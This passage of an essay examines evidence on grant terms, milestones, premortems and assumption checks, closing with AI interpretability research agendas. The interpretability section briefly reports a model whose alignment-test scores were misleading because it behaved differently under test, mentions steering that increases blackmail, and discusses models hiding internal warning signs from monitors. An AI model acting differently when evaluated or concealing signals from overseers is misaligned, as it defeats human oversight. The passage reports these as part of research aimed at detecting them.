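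The study itself compares standard NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that funds biologists on very different terms.

| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A scientist, who may change projects | A particular project with defined deliverables |
| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
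| What reviewers ask for | The scientist's five best papers and a short plan for the next five years | A long list of accomplishments and, often, preliminary results |
| What happens if renewal fails | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other money | The grant ends |

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to find most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from characteristics such as career age, earlier funding and highly cited papers. After dropping people with no close counterpart in the other group, they had 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees, then compared how each group's output changed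 over time.

In the preferred estimates, the appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent. It nearly doubled the number in the top 1 percent. Appointees also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. They took up newer topics, and their later work overlapped less with their earlier work. These results are roughly what one would expect if the scientists had started to take bigger risks.

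But the institute did not choose its investigators at random, and its panels may be good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Its investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Even if the funding terms made the difference, the study can't show which term mattered. Appointees got more time, more freedom, better feedback and a gentler end to funding if they weren't renewed, all together, so defined deliverables could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

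Howard Hughes investigators write plans too, since their renewal packet includes a proposal for the next five years. About 15 percent lost their appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, but how much they had achieved made a clear difference only at the second. The gap in output between appointees and prize winners opened only after four or five years, when a scientist on a three-year grant would already have had to apply for renewal.

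These scientists resemble the alignment group more than the founders do, because many of them could change their questions as they learned. But they were already among the best in established fields, where other scientists could recognize a good result.

### A threshold that the old method can meet

Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists behind the Howard Hughes study, had a theory of why such terms might matter. In an invented example that illustrates his main idea, a scientist has two years of funding and a reliable method that produces one result a year. A new method has a 30 percent chance of producing three results a year. If it fails, the scientist gets nothing in the first year and returns to the reliable method for the second.

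1. With the reliable method, the scientist gets 1 + 1 = 2 results.
2. With the new method, the scientist can expect 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 results in the first year and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 in the second, or 2.5 in all. The new method is worth trying.
3. Now suppose the funder stops paying anyone who has no result after a year. If the new method fails, there is no second year. The expected total falls to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the scientist should stay with the reliable method.

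The funder made the results it wanted less likely. If it had instead asked the scientist to find out within a year whether the new method worked, the scientist could have met that milestone even if the answer was no, and the new method would still be worth 2.5 results.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested this reasoning with 379 volunteers at Harvard Business School. Each volunteer ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price, and the lemonade's color, sugar and lemon content. All of them received a letter from the previous manager, who had done fairly well selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district. The best strategy was to sell sweet pink lemonade at a low price near a school. The experimenters varied only how they paid the volunteers.

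| Pay | Share of choices away from the business district in the first ten periods | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same threshold, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

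Francs were the game's currency, worth a cent each. The last column leaves out people whose game ended early.

The 800-franc threshold is the closest thing to a milestone in any of these studies. Volunteers could reach it by following the old manager's advice, so the safest way to stay in the game was not to explore. The promise of 250 francs probably helped, much as two further years of support might help a Howard Hughes investigator. That result is less certain, because when Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, the harm from the threat of removal was still clear but the payment's benefit could have been due to chance.

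The letter also said that its writer had never tried another location and that other places might need a very different strategy. Every volunteer therefore began with a written plan and a warning about its main untested assumption. Although the letter was the same for everyone, twice as many people found the school under the most forgiving contract as under ordinary profit sharing. The potential loss from leaving the plan strongly affected their behavior.

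Keeping written records did not seem to hinder exploration either. Ederer and Manso gave all volunteers a table for recording their choices and profits. Those paid only for the last ten periods explored the most, and 82 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 55 percent of those on a fixed wage.

This is still an hour-long game in which people earned about $24. As in the maze experiments, the designers had placed the best answer away from the obvious one and made improving the old strategy barely worthwhile. A research group doesn't know whether there is a better answer away from its current approach. The result also needs to be replicated. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a replication with two colleagues, using at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in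 March 2026.

### Milestones that managers can change

The US Department of Energy's research agency ARPA-E sets milestones for its projects but doesn't treat them as fixed. Its program directors change milestones, budgets and timelines while projects are running, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which examined the agency's first six years.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study these changes. Program staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. They changed projects often, most commonly the timeline, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that a funder can take bigger risks at the start if it manages projects this actively afterward. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney,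 2024) finds that the agency's directors do take such risks, favoring proposals that reviewers disagree about.

A milestone can therefore prompt a discussion about what to do next instead of ending the funding. But Goldstein and Kearney did not compare ARPA-E's projects with similar ones that had no milestones. They found that projects whose timelines were shortened or budgets reduced were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. The staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have hurt the results. Researchers who expect cuts after a bad quarter may also avoid work likely to produce one, and experiments that nobody proposed don't appear in data on changes to projects.

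ARPA-E's work is also less open-ended than the alignment group's. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe the agency's model as suited to "mission-oriented research" on early-stage technologies. A battery team may not know how to reach its target, but it can measure how close its battery comes. If the alignment group decided to study something other than supervision, a program director would have to judge a change in the target itself.

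### Stating a plan and paying for leaving it

The founder trials and the lemonade experiment suggest that penalties do more harm than written statements. In the founder trials, nobody penalized a change of mind, and the people who stated their theories more carefully gave up on more of them. In the lemonade experiment, everyone had the same statement, and people explored much less when they could lose their place after a bad start. The Howard Hughes study fits this pattern but could also fit several others.

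However, these studies don't rule out that a research group becomes more stubborn when it lists its assumptions and then ignores the list. The lemonade sellers were working from somebody else's letter, and people may find it harder to abandon a belief they have written down themselves, especially in front of colleagues, even if no money is at stake. The founders did state their own beliefs, but their instructors also taught them to test those beliefs, which a group that only writes a list is not taught to do.

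The evidence also does not favor removing consequences altogether. Volunteers on a fixed wage explored less than those paid for later success, even though exploring could not reduce their pay, and they spent less time on each decision. Howard Hughes investigators eventually have to show results. A funder that wants exploration should probably delay the consequences and choose carefully what they depend on.

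For the alignment group, a milestone such as "reviewers catch 20 percent more errors than last year" resembles the 800-franc threshold, because the group could reach it by refining its current technique. A better milestone might be to find out by December whether reviewers catch fewer errors as the gap between their knowledge and the model's widens. The group can meet that milestone even if the answer counts against its agenda. The funder could also promise six more months of support if the group reports that its central belief is false, so that nobody would immediately lose their job because of an honest report.

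### A trial that would separate the two

None of these studies gave some research groups a list of assumptions and withheld it from others. A trial that did so would also have to vary what happens to groups that depart from their plans. It could work like this:

1. A large funder recruits groups that are starting exploratory projects in basic research.
2. It assigns half of them at random to write a list of load-bearing assumptions and revise it every six months. The other half spend the same amount of time discussing their plans without writing a list, so that any difference isn't due to the extra meetings.
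3. Within each half, it assigns some groups at random to a grant whose renewal depends on milestones from the original plan. The rest get a grant of the same size and length that they keep even if they change direction.
4. An independent team holds the lists. Where renewal doesn't depend on the plan, the funder never sees them.
5. Interviewers who don't know which groups wrote lists phone everyone regularly and ask open questions about the work. They can't ask "what are you assuming?", because that would prompt every group to start a list.
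6. After five years or more, outside experts who don't know the assignments judge how novel and how useful the work was, and whether each group changed direction too early, too late or about when it should have.

If groups with lists explore less even when their funding is secure, then writing assumptions down does make research more rigid. If they explore less only when renewal depends on the plan, the penalties are the cause. The interviews would also show whether groups put their real doubts on a list that the funder will read.

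The main obstacle is size. Suppose 30 percent of groups without lists make a major change within 18 months, and the list raises this to 40 percent, about as large an effect as the founder training had on quitting. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of groups needed on each side is about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

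That makes about 700 groups. To find out whether the list's effect depends on the penalty, the researchers would have to compare two such differences. Detecting a ten-point gap between them would take about four times as many groups, or 2,800. A funder of biomedical research might be able to run a study that large, but a funder of alignment research could not. If the effects were twice as large, about 180 groups would be enough to detect one difference and about 720 to compare two.

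A laboratory version could come first and would take weeks instead of years. *Nudging innovation* has already adapted the lemonade-stand experiment to vary how prominent the risks are without changing the pay. Experimenters could instead use the same pay schemes as before and ask half the players to write down what the old manager's strategy assumes before the first period. Players who wrote "the business district is the best place to sell" might be the first to leave it, or they might keep following the old manager's strategy for all 20 periods.

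## Whether the exercises find the assumptions that matter

A trial of assumption lists in research would be worth running only if such lists do some good on ordinary plans. In 1993 Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and they thought that following a single plan for years wouldn't either, unless there was a competing plan to compare it with. For example, if an army hedges against losing its foreign bases and then keeps them, nobody learns much about the method used to choose the hedge.

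ABP's inventors settled for asking whether planners found it useful. They called it a success by that test because Army planners had used it for doctrine and personnel, though they thought its value outside the Army was still an open question. But they were judging their own method, and people can enjoy an exercise that doesn't help them or ignore one that does. In a survey of 80 analysts at a US intelligence agency, one in three said they never used structured techniques such as the key assumptions check, even though official standards required analysts to use them routinely.

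Looking at results would be more informative. An exercise could lead people to list more assumptions, judge more accurately how confident to be in their plan, or make better decisions. A team can list more assumptions without improving its judgment of the plan or its decisions.

### Longer lists

The best-known number about premortems comes from Gary Klein's 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Klein cites Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) and reports that people who imagine an event has already happened become 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes."

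As Collins points out in *The premortem*, Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experiment didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so it doesn't support the word "correctly".

The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons are as good as the others or just padding. Suppose a team would normally list ten ways its plan could fail, two of which are real threats. A 30 percent increase would bring the list to 13. If the three new reasons are as good as the first ten, the team can expect to name 2.6 real threats. If they are padding, the team still has only two and has to pick them out of a longer list.

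Later experiments compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise. In one, 72 people produced about as many reasons with either method. In another, 82 people produced more with the premortem. So even the premortem's effect on the number of reasons may depend on what it is compared with.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring quality in an experiment that Collins describes. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

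The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks. The plan was based on a real case in which people had missed some serious problems, and the premortem teams were also better at naming those. This is the best evidence that any of these exercises finds assumptions that matter, because the experimenters could compare the teams' answers with problems that people had actually missed.

The evidence is one experiment with between 17 and 25 teams. Brainstorming is also a weak baseline, since groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer distinct ideas than the same people working alone. In Klein's version of the premortem, people write down their reasons privately before sharing them, so some of the advantage may come from the private writing. The alignment group could get that benefit by writing privately, without imagining a disaster.

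ABP seems to have no comparable test. Dewar and colleagues say planners can't know when they have found every important assumption. They think missing a few in one planning cycle matters much less than spending time on the most important ones already found. That is reasonable for an army that will plan again, but a research group may have less time to recover if it misses the assumption its whole agenda depends on.

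The group could make a rough estimate of what it has missed by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two members make lists without consulting each other. Suppose one lists 12 load-bearing assumptions, the other lists ten, and six appear on both lists. The second member found half of the first member's assumptions. If that member found half of all the assumptions there are, the total is

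12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two lists contain 16 different assumptions, so about four are missing. This estimate is valid only if the members search independently and all assumptions are equally easy to notice. Colleagues who have worked together for two years probably share blind spots, so more than four are likely missing. A large overlap between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they are nearly complete, though a small overlap would be a clear sign that many assumptions are missing.

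### Lower confidence

The effect of premortems on confidence has more support. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

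Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with a different plan. They asked 53 students to evaluate a plan that gave everyone at a university five days to change their email password after a security breach. Some students did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, by a margin of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no clear difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

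Veinott worked on both studies and Klein on the earlier one, so these aren't independent replications. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) is a more independent check, with three preregistered studies and a pilot that included 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result.

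But lower confidence isn't necessarily better calibrated. People are well calibrated if the plans they call 70 percent likely to succeed actually succeed about 70 percent of the time. Suppose a premortem lowers a team's confidence from 90 percent to 70. The team is now closer to the truth if such plans work 60 percent of the time, but further from it if they work 95 percent of the time. The students never carried out the lockdown plan, so nobody knows whether they were overconfident or underconfident, either before the exercise or after it.

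In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) make this point about structured techniques in general. They argue that the techniques treat bias as if it ran in only one direction. For example, trainers warn analysts about overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident. Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across more than 2,000 forecasts, so following advice to be less confident would have made their forecasts less accurate.

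Most research groups are probably too confident in their own agendas, since people who doubted an agenda would be less likely to join. This is a guess, and individual members may differ. One member of the alignment group, for example, already expects the worst from most plans, and a premortem might not improve that person's judgment.

Gandhi also found that people who did a premortem were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Gandhi studied individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team reviewing a shared plan may behave differently. Still, the alignment group's premortem could list uncooperative AI developers and sudden jumps in AI progress without anyone mentioning that the group's experiments are too small. ABP could have the same weakness, because its inventors were mainly interested in assumptions about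 things the Army didn't control. To counter this, the group could require that half the reasons on each person's list be about the group itself.

### Better decisions

Very little of the evidence covers what people do after the exercise. In the torpedo experiment, the faculty panel also judged that the premortem teams proposed more effective changes to the plan, but nobody built the torpedo to test them. Gandhi gave participants a chance to act, such as by doing more research or changing a prediction, and found that people who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so.

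The most favorable result comes from 52 Army cadets who completed six timed field exercises in teams. They used the premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military review of the plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The premortem thus improved performance over a serious alternative, but the cadets found out within minutes or hours how their plan had worked. The founder trials also measured what people did, but the founders were trained to test assumptions as well as state them.

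Intelligence agencies have taught structured techniques to thousands of analysts. In a 2016 review for RAND, Artner and colleagues found that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few relevant studies were old and had mixed results.

| Technique | What analysts do | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Structured hypothesis testing | Compare explanations by a set procedure | Much better accuracy in one of two experiments, little effect in the other |
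| Analysis of competing hypotheses | List every explanation, rate the evidence against each, and keep the one with the least against it | Less confirmation bias, but only among people with no intelligence background |
| Scenario development | Describe several possible futures | Less accurate predictions in two experiments |
| Devil's advocate | Argue against the preferred view | Not always a real reexamination, and sometimes more confidence in the original view |

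The table doesn't include the key assumptions check, the technique closest to ABP, because none of the studies tested it. No controlled trial of it seems to have appeared since. Its supporters can cite experience and a plausible argument, but no measured effect on accuracy.

Artner and colleagues did find the check in use when they examined 63 intelligence papers. One CIA paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each assumption, it gave the evidence on both sides, the gaps in knowledge, what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix rated confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it. The alignment group might write something similar about its belief in practicing on weaker systems.

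The reviewers thought the paper was good forward-looking analysis. More generally, they found that papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. This is to be expected, since several of the techniques consist of listing alternative outcomes, and analysts may have chosen them for questions with several plausible answers. The reviewers didn't score the papers for accuracy.

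Chang and colleagues also object that the techniques ignore noise, the random variation in judgments of the same evidence between people or by one person on different days. This helps explain why a careful procedure might not improve accuracy, since breaking one large judgment into many small ones creates more opportunities for noise. An analyst comparing five hypotheses against 12 pieces of evidence has to make 60 ratings of how "consistent" they are, and the instructions don't define the word. In a later experiment, British analysts who used this technique on a probability problem were no more accurate than colleagues who reasoned in their own way, and sometimes gave less coherent answers.

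ABP requires fewer ratings, but it depends on judgments about which two careful people could disagree, such as whether a change to the plan would be "significant" or an event is "plausible". In the British experiment, the researchers improved accuracy substantially by making the analysts' probabilities logically consistent and then averaging them. A research group can do something similar in ten minutes by having each member privately write down the chance that an assumption is true and then averaging the answers. If the answers range from 20 to 90 percent, the members should probably find out why before they do anything else.

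In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that structured techniques are useful even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that people can review and revise as events develop. This is a sensible reason to write assumptions down, even if the exercise finds nothing that a good conversation would have missed. But the record helps only if someone goes back to it and can tell what was wrong.

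### When nobody knows the right answer

Artner and colleagues explain that accuracy is hard to score even in intelligence work because the reviewer must understand the subject and know the correct answer, and a simple score would reward analysts for choosing easy questions. Artner and colleagues suggest choosing a question that the agencies couldn't answer with certainty at the time but later got reliable information about, such as the properties of a secret foreign weapon that was later seen in battle.

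Both requirements are harder to meet in research. The alignment group may not learn for years whether practicing on weaker systems prepares people to supervise stronger ones. And if only three groups in the world work on its technique, the people who wrote its list of assumptions are also the best able to judge it.

A test like the torpedo experiment could use old research programs whose outcomes are now known. Experimenters would give participants the original proposal, ask them to find its load-bearing assumptions, and check whether they named the one that failed. But anyone expert enough to find that assumption probably already knows the outcome. For example, any chemist today who was asked about Prout's hypothesis would mention isotopes at once.

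The alternative is to collect lists now and grade them later. Suppose 40 groups each rank their five most important assumptions and seal the list. The list has to be short because a list of 2,000 would contain almost any belief that later proved false. After five years, 16 of the groups have changed direction because a belief turned out to be false. If 12 of those beliefs were among the top five, the method looks useful. If only three were, the groups mostly worried about the wrong things. A comparison with groups that didn't use ABP would show whether the method adds anything. But a false belief that nobody has discovered yet would count as a success, and in alignment those may be the most dangerous.

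Groups can get some feedback sooner by turning parts of a belief into forecasts. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend adding forecasting to structured techniques rather than replacing them. The alignment group might forecast an 80 percent chance that reviewers without chemistry training will catch at least half of a model's errors in next spring's experiment. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The group would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the reviewers succeed and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they fail. After 30 such forecasts, the members would know something about their own calibration, at least on questions that resolve within months, but they could still be badly wrong about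 systems nobody has built.

They also need people who don't share their blind spots. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods such as the key assumptions check don't help analysts interpret the reports they read, because interpretation takes deep knowledge of the subject. An outsider with a checklist may be little help, so an expert who disagrees with the group is a better choice. While reading their sample, Artner and colleagues noticed, without any special exercise, that one memo relied on a crucial and debatable assumption its authors hadn't examined. Researchers who think success on weak systems is no evidence about strong ones would find the alignment group's central assumption just as easily, and could probably name a few others that the group has never considered.

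## An interpretability team that listed its load-bearing beliefs and changed its goal

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has published a list of its load-bearing beliefs and an account of why it gave up its main goal. With these, we can ask what an earlier list would have changed.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times before it produces the next word. Nobody designs these steps by hand, so researchers work out afterward what the numbers mean. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for almost complete reverse-engineering of models. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved to problems it could study on today's models, using proxy tasks to measure its progress.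 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

### A better score on an unclear measure

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A single number inside a model rarely means anything by itself, because the model uses it for many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate the concepts:

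1. It rewrites an activation as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero.
2. It rebuilds the original activation from the few features that aren't zero.
3. Researchers train it to rebuild activations accurately while using as few features as possible.
4. They then look at which texts make a feature active and guess what it stands for.

The team hoped to produce an understandable description of any activation, which would have made many other problems in interpretability easier. It measured how well the model still worked when the autoencoder's rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, for a given number of active features. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2.0, and it rises to 5.0 if researchers delete an activation but only to 2.3 if they use the rebuilt version. The autoencoder has then recovered (5.0 − 2.3) / (5.0 − 2.0), or 90 percent, of the performance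 lost by deleting the activation.

The team found designs that improved this kind of score, and showed that the technique did not break when applied to very large models. But nobody knew what an autoencoder that recovered 93 percent could do that one at 90 percent couldn't, and a perfect score, which would have been fantastic, seemed highly unrealistic. The team writes that it learned little either way about its original hope in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the technique. Nanda called the measures "pretty mediocre metrics" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement.

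The team learned more once it asked what people could do with autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Another group did find autoencoders better at spotting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget particular knowledge also went badly. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Two researchers studying why models make up facts found features that seemed to be active only for people or places the model had information about. When they artificially strengthened these features, the model made up answers where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know.

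So autoencoders helped researchers who didn't know what they were looking for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had focused its research on autoencoders in August 2024, then moved most of its effort elsewhere after mainly negative results. The team didn't think the technique was useless, but it thought the results didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

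### The two premises on the list

The announcement's section "Which Beliefs Are Load-Bearing?" gives two premises: that the team's main priority is making sure AGI goes well, and that it wants its work to pay off within about ten years.

The team says either premise is enough to motivate some of its approach. Someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks has less use for a theory of change, it says, but should still test their insights on objective tasks. Someone who is confident that AGI is a long way off will feel less urgency, but the team thinks quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps.

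By RAND's definition, neither premise is likely to be load-bearing, because the team would do roughly the same work without the first and much of the same work without the second. The approach depends more heavily on other beliefs in the announcement. The last column of this table shows the negation test for four of them.

| Belief | What the team says about it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
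| Success on a good proxy task is evidence of progress toward the real goal | Researchers must keep checking, because a proxy can stop tracking the goal | Most of the approach fails, since proxy tasks decide which work continues |
| The first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models | Likely if they arrive soon | Methods may not carry over, and basic science looks more attractive |
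| Partial understanding of a model is enough | Near-complete reverse-engineering isn't needed for AGI to go well | The team has given up a goal it needed |
| Researchers more often stick with a bad idea too long than drop a good one too soon | True of many researchers, though the team disagrees internally about how much curiosity-driven work there should be | Strict time limits do more harm than good |

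Most of these beliefs appear in the team's replies to objections. Critics attack whatever a plan seems to depend on, so a group making its own list could start with the answers it usually gives them.

### Two weeks, then a test

The team still lets people follow their curiosity, but within limits. It asks them to start in a promising setting, such as a recent model that has behaved badly in real use. It is wary of very small models and of ones that researchers have altered to misbehave, because their quirks may not appear elsewhere. People can then explore freely for a set time, ideally two weeks, or longer for slower kinds of research. Every few days they should ask whether they have found anything, and at the end they should talk to someone outside the project.

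At that point they look for a proxy task that would show whether their insight is real. They can choose the task after the fact, and it can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect, but the result has to mean something outside interpretability. "This feature seems to represent awareness of being tested" is weaker evidence than "strengthening this direction makes the model blackmail people more often." If they can't find a task, the team advises them to stop, though they may extend the deadline once, by another fixed period.

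One project the team supervised shows how this can work. Two researchers compared a model trained to reason through problems with its version from before that training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks. When the researchers gave the older version the word "Wait", it continued fairly well. They guessed that the training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, since the older version could already do it. To test this, they had the older version write the answers and used the newer one only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the newer model's performance.

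These rules are much like the learning loops that Rice and colleagues proposed for companies, except that the team lets researchers start without stating any assumptions.

### A month or two without a crisp goal

Jack Lindsey leads a five-person group at Anthropic that works more loosely. Its members pick an interesting question or a strange behavior and try things until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The group's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model's perfect score on alignment tests was misleading. That work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating a test as real use.

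A project Lindsey supervised is a harder case for the DeepMind rules. It began with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?" (the Assistant is the helpful character that chatbots play by default). The researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal. The DeepMind team concedes that if the researchers had started from proxy tasks, the project "may not have gone anywhere".

The project became *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three openly available models play 275 characters and answer the same 240 questions under five instructions for each character, which gave 1,200 answers per character from each model. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer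 and consultant. The order of the characters was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end.

Lu and colleagues then found that models drifted away from the Assistant end of this direction when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models to reflect on their own workings, and that this drift predicted harmful or bizarre answers. When the researchers kept activations within their normal range along this direction, the models gave fewer such answers and remained as capable as before.

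A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the exploration at four weeks, perhaps before the researchers had found anything. The DeepMind team attributes the success to Lindsey's group having unusually good research taste and often being among the first to look inside new models, where there is plenty left to discover. It expects most of its readers to have neither advantage. This is plausible, but a similar explanation could be given for any exception to a rule. People write up the long explorations that worked, and nobody has counted how many others, by Lindsey's group or anyone else, led nowhere.

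### Newton, Darwin and the next ten years

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo objected to its whole style of reasoning. Ngo argued that researchers who think about theories of change, comparative advantage and a payoff within ten years steer themselves away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Ngo wrote of the greatest breakthroughs that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance." Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories.

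Like the argument from stepping stones, this argument describes how the greatest discoveries came about but not how often curiosity leads to one. Plenty of people in Newton's time, including Newton, followed their curiosity into alchemy. The DeepMind team accepts that Ngo might be right about breakthroughs and wants part of the field to work that way, but it thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. It admits that it finds the balance of the field hard to judge.

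Ngo also worried that the goal would drift. Work toward the goal "stop models acting differently when tested" could help engineers fix a model or turn into a search for evidence that would persuade politicians and company leaders. Ngo wanted more work of a scientific kind, which might explain something fundamental about intelligence and let people know beforehand that a method will work.

Rohin Shah, who heads the wider DeepMind safety group, replied that many people expect a series of modest improvements to reduce the risk substantially. Shah argued that most progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks it could work for alignment should usually prefer it. Shah pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, on which an improvement that raises a 50 percent chance to 60 percent would raise a 2 percent chance only to about 3 percent. Modest improvements are therefore worth much more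 to someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain than to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

Shah had assumed that Ngo was in the second position, or close to it, but Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent. Ngo's actual reason for doubting modest improvements was that engineering without understanding can easily do harm, so relying on it means relying on luck. Shah admitted being overconfident about Ngo's view, and Ngo admitted treating people who favor modest improvements as though they had given up.

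Shah and Ngo cleared this up only after several rounds of argument. Shah's complaint from the start had been that Ngo should say when a criticism depended on a premise many readers would reject, which is roughly what the DeepMind team had tried to do in its own list. The exchange is a small point in favor of stating premises, because Shah guessed wrong despite knowing Ngo's writing well enough to cite several pieces of evidence for the guess.

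### The case for full understanding

A few days after the announcement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the goal that DeepMind's team had given up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares full understanding to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Programmers who only print out a few values at a time may form a misleading picture, and when they use a debugger they often discover several wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed. Someone who knows why an alignment method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working.

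The two sides agree that researchers need feedback but disagree about where it should come from. The OpenAI researcher would test explanations of a model directly. For example, to test a claim that a small "circuit" inside a model produces a behavior, researchers can disable the rest of the model and see whether the behavior survives. A well-known 2022 paper explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. The OpenAI researcher's group can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the group built its models to be easy to understand.

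The DeepMind team might object that this is just another score to improve, like the autoencoder scores. The worry that came out of 2024 was that nobody knew what an improvement was good for. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve, but that doesn't answer the worry, because the autoencoder scores had plenty of room left too.

One commenter questions whether the goal makes sense, because a model contains far more detail than a person could take in. If the goal is only to give more robust answers than other methods do, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. Another defends the goal, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because acting on a warning sign inside a model creates an incentive for the model to hide it, while a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This commenter would call an agenda promising if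 it could produce results after ten years of effort, and by that standard six disappointing months count much less against it.

Full understanding might also be out of reach in the time available. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor methods that ignore a model's internals will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher grants that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the risk.

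### What the approaches produced in 2026

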